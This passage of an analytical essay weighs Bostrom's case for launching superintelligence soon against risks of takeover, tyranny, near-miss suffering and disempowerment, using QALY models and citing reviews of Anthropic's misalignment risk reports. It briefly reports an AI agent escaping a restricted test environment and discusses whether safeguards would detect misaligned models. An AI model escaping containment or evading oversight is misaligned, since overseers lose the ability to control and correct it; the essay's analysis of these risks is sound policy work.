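u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx))/κ, with κ = 0.004

This function accepts negative totals. A gain of 65 discounted QALYs scores about +57 and an equal loss about −74, so the loss counts about 30 per cent more than the gain. That ratio sounds reasonable, but the function behaves very differently at lower totals. The table covers a launch that either succeeds, making life twice as good as now, or leaves people in misery for as long as a success would have lasted. It shows the highest chance of misery at which launching now is still better than never launching.

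| Weight of a year of misery | Adding up discounted QALYs | Exponential function |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 48% | 43% |
| −10 | 12% | 5.5% |
| −100 | 1.4% | 1 in 2.8 million |

In the last row, misery ten times as deep as in the row above scores about 170,000 times as badly. The studies behind Bostrom's numbers were about length of life, not torment, so they are evidence neither for nor against a slope this steep. Anyone who wants to include both risk aversion and fates worse than death has to choose how the curve continues below zero, and that choice can matter more than anything the studies measured.

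People may also be far more cautious than either function implies. Häggström thinks that if you asked the average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would be more likely to swear in shock than to answer even 1 per cent. He is guessing, and some of that shock would be disbelief that anyone could deliver the 1,000 years. But if he is right, a planner who acted on a break-even risk of 61 per cent would be overruling people about their own lives, which Häggström calls a kind of paternalism.

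### Why priority for the worst off seems to favour speed

Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that accepting this view shortens the best delay before launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

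In the timing formula, the best delay depends strongly on age. If the risk of death starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, with no discounting, someone who can expect another 60 years does best with a delay of 12.7 years. For someone who can expect another ten, the best delay is about four months. Giving extra weight to the second person's interests therefore favours an earlier date. Giving extra weight to people in poor countries also does so, because, as Bostrom points out, they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

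The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Some people feel that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best delay significantly longer, since the young would have the strongest claim and could lose the most. He rejects the view because a successful launch would remove the illness and loneliness that now fill old age. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds were willing to give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

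Bostrom's claim about who has least to lose is true if death is the worst harm a launch can cause, since the older person would lose ten years and the younger one 60. But everyone alive today, however badly off, has a lot to lose if a launch could cause centuries of misery. Misery lasting 1,400 years, at a weight of −10, would leave the older person 14,010 QALYs worse off than never launching, and the younger one 14,060.

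Suppose that one catastrophe in ten leads to such misery and the rest kill everyone. A 50 per cent chance of catastrophe is then as bad as certain death, so the effective risk is 100 per cent. Hurrying is no longer in the older person's interests. Their best delay rises from four months to 6.9 years, even though they have an even chance of dying before it ends. This is still shorter than the younger person's best delay, which is now 19.3 years.

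Some of today's worst-off people might also face more danger than average. A persecuted minority has a lot to gain from a good launch, but it would probably be among the first victims if its persecutors gained permanent power. Bostrom includes the "downtrodden" among those who should prefer an early launch. That is plausible for people whose main problem is poverty or disease, but much less so for those who suffer mainly from oppression by their government.

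### Priority by prospects or by final outcomes

Bostrom picks out the worst off by how they would fare without superintelligence. One could instead give priority to whoever turns out worst off after the launch, and the two methods can give opposite answers.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) opens with a US task force's 2009 advice against routine breast screening for women in their forties. The task force judged that screening would do each woman slightly more harm than good on average. But screening would have greatly helped the unluckiest women, those with undetected cancer.

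They imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who are about to go blind. A stranger can give both children one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with considerably impaired sight, which has a value of 0.8. The second gives one child perfect sight, with a value of 1, and leaves the other with severely impaired sight, with a value of 0.65. Each child has an even chance of getting perfect sight.

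The second medicine offers each child an average of 0.825, so anyone who looks only at the children's prospects should choose it. But suppose the stranger knew Adam would be the lucky one. Someone who cares about the worst off would then choose the first medicine rather than let Bill go nearly blind so that Adam could see perfectly. The same is true if Bill would be the lucky one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if you know you would make the same choice whichever way things turned out, you should make it now.

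The same reasoning can reverse the case for a launch. Suppose that a launch would certainly give 99 per cent of people 1,400 good years and the other 1 per cent 1,400 years of misery, with each year of misery counted as −10 QALYs, and that nobody can tell in advance who the victims will be. Each person can then expect an average of 1,246 QALYs, compared with 40 if nobody launches. Since everyone's prospects improve, priority by prospects favours launching, however much extra weight it gives to people with poor prospects.

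Now give priority by final outcomes instead, and let each QALY below zero count ten times as much as one above it:

(0.99 × 1,400) − (0.01 × 14,000 × 10) = −14

This is less than 40, so the launch should not go ahead. The answer changes once QALYs below zero count more than about 9.6 times as much. If the share of victims fell by 10 per cent with each year of waiting, the best delay would rise from zero to about 16 years. This simple rule gives no extra weight to people who die during the wait. They are badly off too, and giving them extra weight would shorten the best delay.

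Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument does not apply when everyone's fate is the same, a limit that matters a great deal for AI. If a launch either kills everyone or saves everyone, what you would choose with full information depends on which of these would happen, so the principle cannot settle whether to launch. It also does not settle the question if there is only a small chance that a cruel regime takes over, because in most futures the launch would turn out well. The principle rules out a launch only if you would regret it in every future that you think possible.

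The legal scholar Matthew Adler goes further. According to *Matthew D. Adler*, Voorhoeve's review of his book on fairness, he would first adjust each person's final well-being to give priority to the worse off, then add up the results and choose the policy with the highest expected total. Under this rule, a 1 per cent chance that everyone suffers is as bad as a certainty that 1 per cent of people do. With the tenfold weight, the rule would reject both launches.

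A rule that gives priority to the worst off by final outcomes can reject an option that is better for every person, judged by what anyone knows at the time. That is hard to accept for a shared risk, because nobody gains at anyone else's expense. If it is reasonable for one person to take a gamble alone, it is odd to forbid eight billion people the same gamble when they would win or lose together. The rule is more convincing when some people would end up happy and others in torment.

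*Ex ante* means "before the event". *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* defends priority by prospects, roughly on the grounds that people may risk great suffering for their own great happiness, but nobody may impose great suffering on one person to make another happy. A launch does both unless everyone faces the same risk. If the likely victims are dissidents or members of a hated minority, their prospects are already worse than other people's, so even priority by prospects counts somewhat against the launch.

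### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Even with a tenfold weight on misery, enough happiness can make up for any amount of it. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) examines an argument that happiness sometimes cannot do this. According to Southan's *Summary: The weight of suffering*, the view is that no amount of well-being in other people can counterbalance a certain level of lifetime suffering.

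The argument compares whole populations and has two main premises. One is that adding a happy population makes things worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with it. The other is that some populations in torment are worse than any number of people whose lives are only just not worth living. Roughly, then, take any happy population, however large:

1. Adding it together with enough slightly bad lives is worse than adding nobody.
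2. Replacing the slightly bad lives with the torment makes things worse still.
3. So adding the happy population together with the torment is worse than adding nobody.

Both premises are plausible, but someone who cannot accept the conclusion can reject either one. A firm believer in adding up well-being would say that enough slightly bad lives are worse than any fixed amount of torment, and that enough happiness can make up for both.

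The view would forbid any launch that is certain to put someone in such torment for other people's benefit. The outcomes of a real launch are uncertain, however, and if the ban covers every probability above zero, even a tiny increase in the risk of torment would rule out a launch. For example, the ban would forbid a launch that would save billions of lives but raise the chance of unbearable suffering from one in a billion to two in a billion.

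It would have equally strange implications for everyday life. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström observes that crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, just as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. He puts the chance above 10^−30 but sees no reason to worry about it.

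One fix is to ignore probabilities below some level. This cut-off has to apply to the whole course of AI development, not to each step, because small risks add up if people take them repeatedly. Someone therefore has to estimate the total risk. Häggström discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction in return for continued AI development. If each company accepted that risk every time it released a new model, humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases.

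Giving suffering absolute priority would not necessarily favour delay, either. Some people are being tortured now, and more will be tortured during any delay. If a launch would free more people from unbearable suffering than it would subject to it, this view favours launching, even at a high risk of death for everyone else.

### Asking people first

Häggström's main objection to the case for speed is about who decides. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening bridge and asks the family in the back seat whether to jump it, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing them all. He contrasts this driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in Häggström's view had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might depend on the company's next model.

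Medicine's rule for this is informed consent, which is hard to apply to a whole planet. If every person had a veto, one refusal would stop the launch, and the same rule would have stopped most large projects in history. But some people cannot opt out if the launch needs less than unanimous agreement. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent.

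Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections that focus on AI risk, with voters who understand the subject. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he says that at least a solid majority of the world's population must consent. He also complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, an omission he thinks reveals a "shockingly elitist mindset".

Even if two thirds of humanity agreed to a launch, about 2.7 billion people would not have. Democracies do impose risks on people who voted against them, for example by building nuclear power stations or going to war. But those who lose an ordinary vote can try to win the next one, which might not be possible after a launch that went badly.

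*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises two accounts of political legitimacy that help to show what a majority could justify. John Rawls holds that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. A reasonable person might well refuse to endorse a constitution that let a majority risk everyone's life and freedom on a single decision. Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) bases democratic authority on treating people as equals in ways that they can recognise. A worldwide vote on the launch would treat people this way when it was held. But if the launch then left most people permanently powerless, it would destroy the equality that gave the vote its authority, much as a vote to abolish elections would.

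Majority consent would therefore answer the complaint that a few executives had gambled with everyone's lives, but people who said no would still have a complaint, and a claim to whatever protection is possible. Nobody can protect them alone from extinction, but the people in charge of a launch could do more to rule out persecution and could make sure that nobody loses the choice to die. A majority that would be safe under a new regime would have no right to accept the risk on behalf of the regime's likely victims.

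Consent also covers only the risks people know about. Voters who approved AI development after hearing only that it might kill everyone would not have consented to a risk of permanent tyranny or torture. Someone might sensibly accept the risk of death and refuse those other risks.

Requiring consent is a problem for delay too. A woman with terminal cancer who wants superintelligence soon has not agreed to wait, and she will die if the majority votes for delay. Her claim is strong, but weaker than that of the people who refuse the risk. Patients can usually choose a dangerous operation for themselves, but developing superintelligence soon would impose its risks on everyone else as well.

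Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that even unanimous agreement settles the matter. If Adam and Bill were adults and both wanted the riskier medicine, the stranger could still give them the safer one, because neither knows how the gamble will turn out and the medicine belongs to the stranger. The second reason does not apply to AI, because a company that owns its model does not own the lives it would be risking. People's wishes should therefore count for much more.

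A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper complained that it leaves no place for the patient's preferences and lets a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still analyse the options to help them choose. People can analyse the options for AI in the same way, whoever ought to decide. He added that the processes that decide this will probably not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so the practical question is how people might want to nudge the outcome.

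This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, since voters would need something like it too, but it is a weaker defence of acting on the result. A company that launches because its own estimate of everyone's expected QALYs favours launching has made a choice for eight billion people that patients normally make for themselves. It has also chosen the quality weights that the estimate depends on.

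## Whether slower development reduces these harms, and what waiting costs

A harm is a reason to delay AI only if waiting makes it less likely or less severe. The timing formula uses the same yearly rate of decline for every danger, which simplifies the calculation but is unlikely to be accurate. Waiting could greatly reduce one danger, have no effect on another and make a third worse.

### Whether time makes an AI takeover less likely

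Waiting reduces the risk of a takeover if researchers use the time to learn how to build AI that won't attempt one, or how to detect AI that would. How fast they must learn for the wait to be worthwhile depends on how dangerous a launch would be today. In the baseline, where 2.5 per cent of people die each year, rearranging the timing formula gives the slowest rate of progress that would justify any wait.

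| Effective risk of launching today | Smallest yearly fall in risk that justifies waiting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 37% |

People who think a launch would be very dangerous can justify waiting even if progress is slow, while those who think it fairly safe need rapid progress to justify it. The baseline death rate is too high for the next few years. A rate of 1 per cent would lower the second figure from 9.2 to 3.6 per cent.

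A recent review gives some evidence about how well developers understand the risk. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

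The review was short, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. But if they are right, the present safety of these models will not last, because it comes from a weakness that developers are working hard to remove. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its argument that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger.

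The company also raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" between its two reports of 2026, as the blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating is about models that exist now, which have become more capable, whereas the risk in Bostrom's formula is the risk of launching superintelligence on a given date. That risk can fall even as the rating rises, so the higher rating doesn't show that safety research is failing.

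Whether slower development helps depends on how much safety work people do before each increase in capability. Suppose developers would normally reach superintelligence in ten years, and a tax on computing slows all AI research to half speed. They would then launch after twenty years with the same knowledge and the same risk, and another 17 per cent of the people now alive would have died. A delay helps if it stops capabilities from advancing while safety research continues. Matthew Barnett, who has doubts about pausing, thinks people learn to make technology safe by using it. The METR review only partly supports this view, since people cannot learn how to contain a strong system from weak ones unless the weak and strong systems behave alike.

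AI may also change how much research can be done in a year. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If AI can do safety research, a one-year pause could achieve more than it would have a few years ago. Without a pause, the same AI would also speed up capabilities research.

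### Fast progress, slow progress and tyranny

Rapid progress could help a small group take power. Bostrom thinks it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A lead that short may not matter much at today's pace. But if AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the leader might overpower everyone else before they could respond.

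Faster development would also give people less time to think. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last hundred years of technology arriving in ten, with events speeding up to match. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

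MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people must prepare for some problems in advance, including the danger that whoever controls superintelligence takes over, though they don't claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress overall. Governments could make sure that data centres and chip factories are spread across several democracies, and that many groups have access to the best AI. Countries and companies could also agree to share power afterwards. Such an agreement is easier to reach while nobody knows who will win, because a winner would have little reason to sign it.

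Slower development gives people more time to deal with these harms, but someone has to enforce it, which is why Bostrom worries that a pause could lead to totalitarian rule. Exempting national security would add to this danger by shifting AI work to the armed forces, where there is less democratic oversight.

A longer pause would need more intrusive enforcement. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about two chips in ten years. Inspectors could enforce a one-year pause by watching a few dozen very large data centres, but after ten years they might have to watch anyone with a good computer. A pause that also banned research on algorithms would slow this trend, but the authorities would have to police what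 researchers think about and publish.

The chance of tyranny could therefore fall during a delay, stay the same or rise. Suppose that launching today carries a 40 per cent risk of death, which falls by 10 per cent a year, and a 10 per cent risk of permanent tyranny. Suppose also that life under the tyranny has a negative value half the size of the positive value of success.

| What happens to the risk of tyranny during the wait | Best delay |
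|---|---|
| It falls by 10 per cent a year, like the risk of death | 10.3 years |
| It stays at 10 per cent | 8.8 years |
| It rises by one percentage point a year | 4.1 years |
| There is no risk of tyranny at any date | 7.3 years |

In the third row, including tyranny shortens the best delay by three years, even though tyranny is much worse than death in this example. In the second row, waiting has no effect on tyranny but is still slightly more attractive than in the last row. This is because a launch that might end in tyranny is worth less, so people lose less by dying before it.

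If progress on alignment lowers the other risks while the risk of tyranny by human rulers stays at 10 per cent, tyranny's share of the total risk of catastrophe rises from a fifth today to about two fifths after ten years.

During a pause, the risk of tyranny would probably fall at first, while countries made agreements and light inspection was enough, then rise as enforcement reached further into people's lives. If so, that risk is a reason to pause for a few years and a reason not to pause for several decades.

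### How partial progress could increase suffering

Alignment research might make some kinds of failure worse before it makes failure rare. A system indifferent to people will probably let them die, but one that is almost aligned could keep them alive in misery.

A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose a launch goes well only if the system cares about people and has an accurate idea of what is good for them. If it doesn't care about people, everyone dies. If it cares but has an inaccurate idea of what is good for them, the result is a near miss. Let a be the chance that developers succeed at each of these two requirements, and suppose the average near miss is three times as bad as death.

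| a | Death | Near miss | Success | Effective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 117% |
| 30% | 70% | 21% | 9% | 133% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 125% |
| 70% | 30% | 21% | 49% | 93% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 81% | 37% |

As developers improve from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance of success rises ninefold, and yet launching becomes a worse idea. More generally, if the average near miss is L times as bad as death, then:

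effective risk = (1 − a)(1 + L × a)

Expected harm rises with a only while a is below (L − 1)/(2L), where L is how bad near misses are on average relative to death. If they are no worse than death, L is at most 1 and progress always helps. However much worse they are, the turning point is below 50 per cent, the value of a at which a launch has a one in four chance of success. In this model, anyone who already gives a launch better odds than that can expect progress to reduce harm.

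Most near misses might also be fairly pleasant. Suppose nine in ten leave people comfortable but powerless, with a quality weight of 0.9, and the tenth leaves them miserable for equally long, with a weight of −10. L is then about 1.2, and the effective risk rises only until a reaches 8 per cent. If the weight of misery is −100 instead, L is about 10 and the effective risk rises until a reaches 45 per cent.

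The model assumes that developers improve at both tasks together. If their chance of succeeding at the second task stays at 50 per cent, and a near miss is three times as bad as death, every improvement at the first makes a launch worse. The value of extra time therefore depends on how safety researchers use it. Work on making failures harmless, such as checks for an error that reverses a system's goal, would reduce suffering even if it did not make success more likely.

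A delay is dangerous if it is long enough to make near misses common but too short to get past them. That doesn't justify launching early, while AI is still too badly aligned to produce many near misses, because in the table a launch at 10 per cent is already worse than certain death. The model also leaves out deliberate cruelty by human rulers, which would become more or less likely as tyranny does.

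### Whether slowness protects people's influence

Slower progress might give people time to protect themselves from gradual disempowerment, or it might only spread the same decline over more years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a good reason to think more time would help. Speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it, including how fast people talk, learn and reach agreement. They compare it to living through the past century's inventions while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. The US medicines regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law requires 15 days' notice.

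Suppose a country holds elections every five years, and each one has a 20 per cent chance of producing laws that permanently protect people's incomes and influence. If AI replaces most workers within five years, the country has time for one election and a 20 per cent chance of protection. If it takes twenty years, the country has time for four elections, and the chance rises to 59 per cent.

But people lose bargaining power as employers and governments need them less. If the first election had a 20 per cent chance of bringing protection, and each later one had half the chance of the one before, four elections would give a 33 per cent chance. That is still better than 20 per cent, but most of the benefit of waiting would be lost. A slow decline might also alarm people less than a sudden one, and so provoke less resistance. And a company has the same reason to replace its staff over twenty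 years as over five, so slower development doesn't remove the cause of the decline.

Delaying a decline helps some people even if nobody prevents it. A 50-year-old woman who keeps her job and some political influence for another twenty years benefits, though much less than she would from the centuries of life that a successful AI launch might give her.

A pause in building more powerful AI might not slow this decline in people's influence, because companies could keep replacing people with the AI they already had. If that AI could do most jobs but could not cure ageing, people would lose their influence without gaining longer lives. Measures that slow the use of AI would address the decline more directly. Bostrom mentions taxes on data centres and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers as policies that would probably slow AI, whatever their purpose.

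### Pauses that backfire or never end

Governments can lift a pause, but people might never be able to remove a ruler whose AI runs the army and police. This difference is a reason to wait when the risks are unclear. It is a weaker reason if only people now alive count, since those who die during the pause cannot benefit when it ends.

A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to someone who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, people might decide to wait a little longer. This could happen without anyone changing their mind if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to have reason to wait. By the time they grew old, a new generation with its own reasons for delay would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it happening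 under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide powers.

For people now alive, a permanent ban is nearly as bad as death, by the same arithmetic that makes speed attractive. They would get about 40 more years instead of 1,400. How much risk of a ban they should accept depends on what they gain by waiting:

- If launching today carries a 50 per cent risk of death that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay adds about 210 expected years of life. It is worth attempting unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above about 24 per cent.
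- If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay adds less than one expected year. A chance of about one in 1,300 that it becomes permanent is enough to cancel the benefit.

A pause that overran but eventually ended would do much less harm. In the first case, if the delay lasted 30 years instead of 9.4 and safety kept improving throughout, people could expect about 668 years of life, compared with 700 from launching immediately. If safety progress stopped after 9.4 years but the delay still lasted 30, the figure would be about 559.

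Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Besides coups, totalitarian enforcement and a permanent ban, they include the following:

- The pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people refuse to pause later when it would help. If a campaign fails and no disaster follows, nobody listens to the next warning.
- Bad regulation produces paperwork that takes time away from real safety work.
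- Development moves to secret programmes or to less careful countries. Governments accuse one another of cheating, or compete harder because the campaign has shown them how important AI is.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends, and people have had no chance to get used to weaker systems.
- The economy shrinks and people fight over what is left, or some campaigners turn violent. AI companies close ranks against safety researchers.
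- People remain exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

Bostrom lists these as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are. He adds that even a failed campaign could bring in more money for safety research. Several items are reasons to expect that a pause would achieve little, which in the formula means a slower fall in risk. Those that add new dangers for survivors, such as conflict or a coup, matter more here, because a count of deaths would also miss part of the harm a pause could cause.

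The dangers also depend on who pauses. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause alone and use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, though a lead of only a few months would make the pause short. A government moratorium could last longer, but brings a greater risk of bureaucracy, military control and coups. An international ban with good inspections could avoid some of those problems, but it would be the most likely to become permanent, because development would have stopped everywhere. He suggests that the United States and China, if neither is ahead, could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

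### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

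This would make the pace depend on evidence instead of a date, much like the policy of testing before launch in Bostrom's models. It is also meant to keep a company from falling behind because it pauses alone. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that this put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. But according to Constantin, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

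The limits mainly target AI takeover. They would do less to prevent tyranny, because a group could control everyone else using AI that people can monitor well. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement that kept several companies close together in AI development might preserve that competition, provided the companies did not use it to keep others out. The limits would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because AI could replace people at work without being much smarter than they are.

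Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. A sum of QALYs for people now alive would usually give a different answer, because a long, comfortable life without power counts for far more than the 40 QALYs expected if superintelligence is never launched. To agree with Altman and Brockman, someone would have to expect that losing control would kill people or make them miserable, or care about something the sum leaves out, such as future generations or self-government for its own sake.

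### What people lose while they wait

If superintelligence would bring better medicine and greater wealth, each year of delay means another year of illness and poverty that it might have relieved, in addition to the deaths it might have prevented.

The Global Burden of Disease study measures illness and injury in years lived with disability, which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a lost year. It estimated 853 million of these for 2017, or about 0.11 for each person then alive. If a launch would cure all illness and injury at once, the average person would therefore lose roughly a tenth of a QALY from a year's delay.

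The harm from illness is small compared with the harm from deaths. When a launch has an even chance of success, the average person loses about 17 expected years of life from a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before it. But at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the loss from deaths is only about 0.4 QALYs, and illness adds roughly a quarter to that.

Poverty and political oppression are harder than illness to convert into QALYs. The World Bank estimated that about 808 million people, a tenth of humanity, were living on less than three dollars a day in 2025. The V-Dem Institute, which rates how democratic countries are, found that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. If extreme poverty lowers the quality of a year of life by 0.3 and autocracy lowers it by 0.1, the average losses across the whole population are about 0.03 and 0.07 QALYs per person per year. Adding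 these to the loss from illness brings the total to about 0.21. This total counts some harm twice, since poor people are often ill because they are poor.

Bostrom's quality weights already include these losses, so adding them to his results as a further reason to hurry would count them twice. If illness, poverty and autocracy together take 0.21 from an average year, removing them would make life about 1.27 times as good. In Bostrom's main case with better lives, life becomes twice as good. The table applies his formula to the baseline risk of 50 per cent, falling by 10 per cent a year, with a discount rate of 3 per cent.

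| What a successful launch improves | Quality of life compared with now | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | The same | 11.3 years |
| Length of life, and an end to illness | 1.13 times as good | 10.1 years |
| The same, and an end to extreme poverty and autocracy | 1.27 times as good | 9.1 years |
| Bostrom's case | Twice as good | 6.7 years |

Ending all three harms shortens the best delay by about two years, and Bostrom's doubling shortens it by more than four and a half years. His doubling therefore represents a much larger benefit from a successful launch than the third row does. Without discounting, ending illness shortens the best delay by less than two weeks, because the value of longer lives already outweighs everything else.

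The wait itself could become more dangerous. Bostrom points out that AI just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons, build swarms of armed drones or start a major war. In his model of a pause, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause only a little, because most of the safety gains come early. In the simpler timing formula, which has no such early gains, the same doubling cuts the best delay from 9.4 to 4.3 years.

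Better medicine in the meantime would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years, even without superintelligence. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait as would die in less than ten years at today's death rates. Slower ageing would also spare people much of the illness that now makes waiting unpleasant, though it would not relieve poverty or oppression.

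The case for speed is most mixed for people who live in autocracies. A year's delay means another year under their present rulers, and a launch that went well could free them. But if their rulers got control of the AI, they could use it to make their rule permanent, and their subjects would lose the chance to outlive them.
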